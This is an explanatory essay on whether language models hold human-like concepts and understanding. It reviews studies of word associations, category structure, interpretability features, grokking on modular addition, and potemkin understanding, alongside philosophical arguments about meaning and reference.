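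The newer models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions less. They also tended to mention a given kind of content for different words than people did. Across the words, the best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.38 with human ones, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and the other two scored about 0.26. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. Versions that had not yet been trained as assistants were moderately closer, so part of the gap may come from how companies train models to answer.

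When the researchers instead asked the models to rate words on 14 scales, the best model reached 0.76, against a human limit of about 0.87. Larger models did better. For the 93 words in both experiments, models reached 78% of the human limit on ratings but only 32% on free listing.

Chlapanis and colleagues then looked inside two Gemma 3 models. For most of the scales, they found an SAE feature whose activation correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Turning up a social feature in the smaller model increased the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points. The features also responded to words outside their category, so they aren't clean representations of emotion or sensation. Still, these models seem to have much of the relevant information but to use it less than people do when the question doesn't call for it.

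### Compression and detail

Models and humans may also differ in how much detail their concepts keep. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters with human data from classic studies of 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The comparison required access to the models' vectors, so it excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

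One study grouped the models' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. In the best layers, the clusters scored about 0.55 for agreement with the categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Word2vec did about as well as many modern models, so word statistics alone are enough to recover the broad categories.

The models matched human judgments much less closely within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models the similarity between an item's vector and its category's vector correlated below 0.2 with human ratings of typicality. BERT, which is much smaller than most of them, reached 0.38. These similarities compare vectors at the input layer, and Llama's choices in the odd-one-out test show that a model's answers can differ from what such similarities suggest.

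Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of detail. They score a division of $n$ items into groups by

$$\mathcal{L} = \log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of items in group $c$, $e_i$ is an item's vector, and $\bar e_c$ is the average vector of the group. The first two terms measure how many bits the group reveals about which item it is. The last measures how spread out the groups are. A lower score means a better balance, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

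The comparison is unfair to people because the clustering method, k-means, chooses groups that minimise the last term. Suppose a model places robin, sparrow and penguin at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and trout, salmon and shark at 6, 7 and 8. Dividing them into birds and fish gives a score of $1 + 2.67 = 3.67$. K-means groups the penguin with the fish, which gives $0.92 + 0.92 = 1.84$. The lower score doesn't show that the model treats penguins as fish, or that it has discarded any detail about them. Human categories would be at the same disadvantage if the distances came from people's similarity judgements. The weak match with typicality is better evidence of a real difference than the compression score.

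### The octopus argument

These comparisons are relevant to an older argument that no model can learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller made it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting their replies, although it has never seen anything they write about. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

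The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate about the world.
2. A model trained on text receives only the words.
3. Nobody can recover that relation from the words alone, however good they are at finding patterns.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

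A good answer to the message about the bear would not settle the matter today, because a language model has read a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from. A failure can also be ambiguous. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a test in which someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would know what was inside, which Keller and Eisenmann attribute to the model never having seen a transparent bag. But in a later study, stating such implications in the prompt resolved many of the errors, so the missing knowledge was something that text could convey.

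### Meaning from relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, which is how it relates to other concepts. They deny that meaning depends on a relation to something outside language. For example, nobody has perceived a prime number, but people know how prime numbers relate to division and to other numbers. If this is right, deciding whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, rather than its training data or objective.

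The dimensions and categories that models share with people support Piantadosi and Hill's claim that models capture important aspects of meaning. But under the same theory, the differences between models and people are also differences in meaning. If colour plays no part in how a model compares objects, its concept of a tomato is not quite the human one. Models' answers are also only indirect evidence, because the theory concerns internal states. The calendar circles and the hierarchies of places are closer to what the theory requires.

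One difficulty is that different things can have the same relations. A ring of seven evenly spaced points doesn't determine which point is Monday, or even that the points are days. Connections to other concepts, such as work and weekends, narrow the possibilities a great deal. Bender and Koller could reply that these connections are still only between words.

### How a vector could refer to the bridge

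In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière accept that representations need a connection to the world but argue that training on text can provide one. People write about the Golden Gate Bridge because the bridge exists, so their writing causally connects it to a vector in the model. That connection isn't enough to make the vector represent the bridge, since the same causal chain also passes through keyboards and web pages. Training must also have favoured the vector because it carries information about the bridge. Training on human feedback can do this when raters reward answers for being true, not just for sounding likely. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière also think that some models can refer to things in the world without such feedback, in limited domains. They take no position on whether these models understand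 language.

Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that words are connected to things through the community of speakers who use them. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because others used his name before them. A model trained on a community's text might inherit reference in the same way, if learning from that text is enough to take part in the community's practice of using names. *Language writ large* argues instead that people connect words to things through their senses and actions, which models lack.

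Ratings of sight and touch can't show which of these accounts of reference is right. Someone who thinks that whales are fish still refers to whales, and people blind from birth can talk about red. A model could likewise refer to the bridge even if it is wrong about how the bridge looks.

*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* cites experiments that decoded the coordinates of colours from the activations of models that had received only colour words. Text therefore contains some of the structure of perception, and Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how far language can be separated from sensory experience at all. This evidence counts against the claim that a text-only model learns nothing about what things are like. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller's narrower premise, because a model might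 represent the distances between colours correctly without its representations referring to colours.

The description of models' input as words alone no longer fits most leading models, which also train on images and human feedback. Claude 3 Sonnet's bridge feature already responded to photographs. The argument still applies to text-only models. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick proposes testing what these models lack by comparing their representations with those of models that have a connection to the world. If the representations don't measurably differ, there is little reason to think that the connection matters for the concepts in question. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of that connection, because too much else changed between them. A better test would be to train the same model twice on the same text, once with images and once without.

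## Whether such representations amount to understanding

A vector in a model could refer to the Golden Gate Bridge without the model understanding anything about the bridge, just as a postcode refers to a street without understanding anything. Beckmann and Queloz argue, however, that features like the one for the bridge give a model a modest form of understanding, and that other internal structures give it more.

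### From connections to concepts

Internal representations that hold many facets of a concept are evidence against the view that a language model only continues strings of words according to how often those words occur together. On that view, a model resembles a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which mimics intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Such a machine could give good answers in any conversation, so good answers alone can't refute the view.

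In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) rejects an argument by Microsoft researchers that GPT-4's performance on psychological tests shows "sparks" of general intelligence. He compares the problem to that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to unintended cues from its handler. He argues that we can credit a child who passes such a test with intelligence because we already know that a child's brain resembles an adult's, but we have no such background knowledge about language models. He thinks evidence about a model's internal workings could support the researchers' claim.

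Beckmann and Queloz build their argument from that kind of evidence:

1. To understand something is to grasp connections, such as how its aspects belong together. Many philosophers accept some version of this.
2. Concepts provide some of these connections, because they allow a person to treat many different descriptions as descriptions of one thing.
3. Some features in language models have the same function. The bridge feature was active for the bridge's name in several languages and for photographs of it.
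4. These features affect what the model writes, as steering shows.
5. A model with such features therefore has a functional counterpart of conceptual understanding.

One could object that grouping things is not the same as grasping a connection between them. A smoke alarm responds the same way to burning toast and burning wood, but it has no concept of fire. However, Beckmann and Queloz think a feature does more than group things. An active feature for cats leads the MLP layers to add related features, such as those for mammals and fur. If a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, these links are a large part of having the concept.

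This reply distinguishes a language model from a smoke alarm, but it changes which evidence matters. The feature's activation in many languages shows only that the model groups those inputs together. The steered model's answer, which mentioned the bridge's colour, towers and cables, is more relevant because it shows that the feature is linked to other features.

### Facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. The lowest is conceptual understanding. The next is state-of-the-world understanding, which means connecting concepts into facts and tracking facts that change. The highest is principled understanding, which means grasping a rule that unifies many facts. For the bridge, the three tiers might be recognising it under different descriptions, knowing that it is in San Francisco, and grasping why a suspension bridge needs anchored cables.

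Their main example of tracking a changing world is the small transformer trained on records of Othello games. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list of past moves doesn't directly show which player owns which square. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it suggested legal moves even in games that began with an opening excluded from its training data. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers changed the model's internal record of who owned a disc, it suggested moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is much better evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

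However, the model seemed to rely on that board less in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few squares are left. Othello also has only 64 squares with three possible states each, so success there doesn't show that a model could keep track of the wider world.

The example of principled understanding comes from an even smaller model, a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 on part of the addition table modulo 113. In this table, sums start again from 0 after 112, so $55 + 71 = 126$ becomes 13. The model soon got every training example right but failed on the rest of the table. After around 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

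By then, the model had learned a method. It represents each number as an angle, adds the angles with trigonometric formulas, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $k$ takes five values. Each value of $k$ corresponds to a circle on which the numbers wrap around at a different speed.

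Several circles are necessary because a wrong answer can score almost as highly as the right one on a single circle, but only the right answer scores highly on all of them. For $55 + 71$, the circle with $k = 1$ gives the right answer, 13, a score of 1 and gives 12 a score of 0.998. The circle with $k = 20$ gives 12 only 0.44. Circles with larger $k$ also give some wrong answers high scores. For example, 69 scores 0.998 with $k = 2$, but about $-1$ with $k = 1$.

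Nanda and colleagues switched off either this mechanism or everything else in the network at several points in training. They found that the mechanism had formed gradually before test accuracy jumped, and that the jump came as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz count this as principled understanding because one compact procedure replaced a long list of facts and also worked for sums outside the training data.

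This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn a principle, but the network was tiny and learned nothing else. The much larger Llama 3.1 8B doesn't answer calendar questions by rotating around a circle of months. The tiny network's procedure is also fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call this "crystallized" understanding and distinguish it from "fluid" understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem.

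### What makes a feature a representation

A feature that is active whenever the bridge comes up is correlated with the bridge, but so are many things that don't represent it. Any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with the subject of the text. Beckmann and Queloz consider a climate model as a comparison. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in its numbers, although no variable in the model stands for a jet stream, and we wouldn't say that the model understands them. They discuss three conditions beyond correlation, the first two from the philosophers Yetman and Williams.

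To count as understanding, a representation of the bridge has to help cause the model's behaviour concerning the bridge. Clamping the feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, so the feature passes a weak version of this test. But the clamped value was far outside the feature's normal range, and a feature could have a large effect there while doing little at normal strength. A more informative test would be to switch the feature off while the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge and check whether the answers get worse.

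The model must also do well at a task because it uses the feature. Beckmann and Queloz think that steering shows this, but in the best-known example, steering made Claude falsely claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the model, but doesn't show that it normally helps the model get things right. The Othello experiment is better evidence, because changing the model's internal representation of the board led to moves that were correct for the changed board. Similarly, replacing the representation of France with that of China inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to correct answers about China.

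Someone who has the concept of a bridge can misapply it, for example by mistaking a pier for a bridge in fog. An internal state that merely correlates with a bridge can't be wrong in this way. Some philosophers think it is enough for misapplication that other people can judge an application correct or incorrect, as they can with a model's output. Others think the internal state must have the function of representing the bridge. On Mollo and Millière's account, training could give it that function. On either view, a model that says "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is misapplying the concept.

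The feature's weak activations are harder to judge. Activating on another San Francisco landmark might be an error if the feature's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, but it is correct if the function is to represent landmarks of that kind. We would have to know what training selected the feature for, and we can't determine this from the activations alone. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the strength of a feature representing a particular object reflects how salient the object is or how much evidence the text provides for it. If so, a weak activation on a text about Alcatraz needn't be an error, since such a text makes a mention of the bridge more likely.

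The bridge feature therefore meets a weak form of the causal condition and probably allows for misapplication. Of the three conditions, explaining success has the weakest evidence. These conclusions cover only what researchers tested, and the feature might well do better in a more careful experiment.

### Several mechanisms behind one answer

Even a genuine representation of the bridge might contribute little to a particular answer about it. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this problem and call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" make many sports more likely, including football. A separate pathway from the name, the only one that depends on who Jordan is, makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives.

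Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds 36 and 59 in several ways at once. One mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, while others work out that it ends in 5 and, more precisely, in 95. Together they produce the right answer. Beckmann and Queloz consider this an example of mechanisms working in parallel, while Kumar and colleagues cite it as evidence that the model lacks a single procedure for addition. Both descriptions fit, but splitting up the task isn't necessarily a sign of confusion, since schoolchildren also work out the last digit of a sum separately from its rough size. It would be more worrying if the model used different procedures to add apples and to add dollars.

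A model can have a mechanism for logic and still make logical mistakes, because other mechanisms sometimes compete with it. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of an argument, but other circuits that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm it. Models were therefore more likely to accept a valid argument about apples being edible fruits than an equally valid one about apples being "institutions".

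Merullo and colleagues tried to separate general mechanisms from specialised ones throughout a model. They measured how sharply the model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. Changing weights that many inputs rely on affects this average more than changing weights that matter only for a few. Removing the components with small effects suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers to factual questions from memory, but left logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text largely intact.

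This result supports the idea of a mix but poses a problem for the three tiers. Beckmann and Queloz count recalling that Marie Curie was a physicist as state-of-the-world understanding, one tier above having concepts. In the experiment, recalling facts depended on the same kind of weights as reciting memorised text. Connecting two concepts through a stored fact may therefore have more in common with memorisation than the three tiers suggest.

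People also rely on shortcuts, so using them doesn't by itself show that a model lacks understanding. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, but they think people are better at noticing when a shortcut fails and at looking for a few principles that cover many cases. They conclude that a model's success, even over a broad range of tasks, doesn't show whether it used a principle or a collection of shortcuts. That success therefore doesn't justify the trust we would place in a person with the same record. It would be more accurate to say that a model understands something in a given task than that it understands it in general, and even to support that claim, researchers would have to intervene on the feature during the task.

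### Correct output from a disordered network

Kumar and colleagues describe fractured entangled representations, which pose a more radical challenge because a network could produce the right output every time and still lack the connections that understanding requires. In their trained skull network, none of the twelve hidden layers represented the two sides of the face as symmetric, and symmetry appeared only in the finished image. Changing a single weight in that network usually distorted the whole skull, whereas changing one in the evolved network could widen the mouth or close one eye.

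Kumar and colleagues still found the difference between the networks when they looked at the main directions of variation instead of individual neurons, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. These checks matter because the trained network might be orderly and only look disordered when examined one neuron at a time, if the relevant directions don't line up with individual neurons.

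The image is meant as an analogy for everything a language model can do. Each pixel position is an input and its colour is the output, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. The experiment therefore proves that a network of any size can behave flawlessly without having orderly internal representations.

The skull comparison is much weaker evidence about how often large language models are disordered. The skull network learned one picture, and copying the left and right sides separately was enough for that. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, which favors reusing what it learns across cases. The evolved network is also an unusual standard for comparison, because people chose its ancestors over many generations and people tend to like symmetrical images. Kumar and colleagues say that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent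 symmetry once for all of them, or might only produce more disorder with a lower error, but they didn't run that experiment.

It is hard to infer how a language model works internally from its behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 in all three trials with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This suggests that its procedure for adding depended on the objects. GPT-4 got both right, but that doesn't settle whether it used a single procedure for both.

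Experiments on small transformers give some reason for optimism. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences produced by several independent processes. A network could represent every combination of the processes' states, which in one case required 242 dimensions, or represent each process separately, which required only 10. (Five processes with three states each would give these numbers, since $3^5 - 1 = 242$ and $5 \times 2 = 10$.) The networks tended to represent the processes separately, and larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. Unlike these processes, however, the facets of a concept usually aren't independent.

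Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce orderly representations. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activations of the first, and rewarded the first network for activations that were easy to reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns than one trained in the usual way. On division modulo 97, a small transformer with this reward reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Without a penalty on large weights, the speed-up was more than a hundredfold.

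The result suggests that internal order has practical benefits, although the reward might also help for other reasons, such as limiting the number of dimensions the network uses. The ordinary transformer also solved the problem eventually, and by then regular patterns had gradually appeared inside it. Given enough time, standard training can therefore produce an orderly network, at least on a small mathematical task.

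### Defining a concept and failing to use it

If a model has one representation of a concept, it should be able to apply what it can define. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that models often could not. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

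Their argument begins with why exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong, and will also get examples wrong in the same way. Because human misunderstandings are this regular, a few well-chosen questions can reveal them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if someone considers the text $x$ a valid use of the concept and 0 if not, and let $f^*$ be the correct judgement. For a keystone $S$, a model has potemkin understanding if

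$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S, \quad\text{but}\quad f \neq f^*.$$

In other words, it passes a test that only a person with the right concept could pass, and still has the wrong concept.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using definitions as the keystones. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The next three columns of the table show how often they then failed to classify examples, generate examples and edit examples to fit the concept. The last two columns come from automated tests in which models graded their own work.

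| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Disagreed with its own examples | Disagreed with its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
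| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

(The overall figures in the last two columns also include OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.)

Guessing would be right half the time when classifying and self-grading, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates in those columns so that 1 represents chance performance. The overall rate of 0.55 for classification therefore means that models misjudged about 27% of the examples. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled, so models failed at these tasks about 40% of the time.

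Mancoridis and colleagues respond to two criticisms. The first is that a definition may be too easy a test, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. They therefore also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, but models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further questions. The second is that people might fail the same tasks, which they answer with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. A measured human error rate would be more convincing, particularly for psychological biases, which people can often define without spotting them in a conversation.

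The automated test in the last column is open to a different criticism, that a wrong grade doesn't always show a misunderstanding of the concept. A model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers in a separate conversation. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound on potemkins, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong whenever the two conflict. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected the answer. Claude may understand what third cousins are and have miscounted the generations.

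The two self-grading tests also rank the models differently. Gemini almost always recognised its own examples but scored worst on its own answers, while Claude did poorly on its own examples but scored best on its own answers. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, their rankings should be more alike.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. This is possible and would fit the evidence that different tasks can draw on different representations. But they tested only behaviour. GPT-4o might have a single good representation of rhyme, which it used to identify its mistake, and still be bad at planning a line that ends with the right sound.

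The study is also a poor guide to current models, since all its models came out in 2024 or early 2025. Even among those, the three reasoning models (o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) rarely disagreed with their own examples, with scores between 0.03 and 0.16, but they didn't do especially well on their own answers, scoring between 0.50 and 0.66.

### Stricter accounts of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz set a fairly low bar for the lowest tier of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a more demanding standard based on human concepts. They regard a concept as a mental model that includes knowledge of causes and lets a person make predictions, draw analogies, reason about what would have happened otherwise, and explain things to others. They see deep understanding as a highly compressed account of causes. Their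 example is astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's many small circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's theory of gravity.

High scores on ordinary benchmarks wouldn't meet this standard. BERT came close to human performance on a test that required choosing the statement that fits an argument. But words such as "not" gave away many of the answers, and when researchers removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer therefore want new tests and methods that reveal the mechanism behind an answer. The modular addition network might meet the standard in its own small domain, because researchers know how it works and it replaced a long table with a short procedure. The bridge feature wouldn't, because it groups descriptions of the bridge without explaining anything about it.

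They thought the language models of 2022, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, largely lacked these abilities, but that judgement can't be carried over to current models. They also allow for a kind of understanding unlike ours, built from more correlations than any person could learn. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that they don't offer their own definition of understanding, and proposes one based on which questions a system can answer and explain.

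In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish two broad families of accounts of understanding, and that proposal belongs to one of them. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists of what a system can do. On model-based accounts, it consists of what the system has inside, and performance is only indirect evidence of it. Either kind of account can add a requirement about the system's history or its experience.

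| Account or requirement | What makes understanding deeper | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | More basic principles, such as Newton's laws instead of Kepler's | Probes, interventions and other ways of examining the system's internal workings |
| Ability-based | Better performance over a wider range, including unfamiliar and hypothetical cases | Tests of generalisation and robustness |
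| The right history | More numerous, direct or accurate connections to the thing itself | Facts about the training data, senses and feedback |
| The right experience | Broader or more intense experience | No widely accepted measure exists |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past measurements in a table and is right on 83% of a test. The other calculates $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and is right on 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score would prefer the table, while someone who cares about internal structure would prefer the equation because it represents how distance depends on time. The equation can also be preferable on an ability-based account if the test includes times missing from the table.

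That solution doesn't work for the two skull networks, which give the same colour for every pixel, so no further input could separate them. On an ability-based account they are equal, unless the account also counts how easily a network can learn or produce something new. On a model-based account they differ, because only the evolved network represents the symmetry of a face. Potemkins matter more on an ability-based account, where a model that can't recognise a haiku lacks part of the understanding of haiku, whatever features it contains. On a model-based account, its failures are only a reason to look for a fault inside.

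A model-based account therefore gives the most weight to the bridge feature. But Chen and colleagues note that the right internal structure may not be enough if it has no effect on behaviour. We might hesitate to say that someone understands gravity if they constantly misapplied Newton's law, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain. To satisfy this concern and Mitchell and Krakauer's standard, researchers would need to find more than a feature for the bridge. For example, they could change a model's representation of how the cables support the road, then check whether its answers about heavy traffic, strong wind and a broken cable all change as an engineer would expect.
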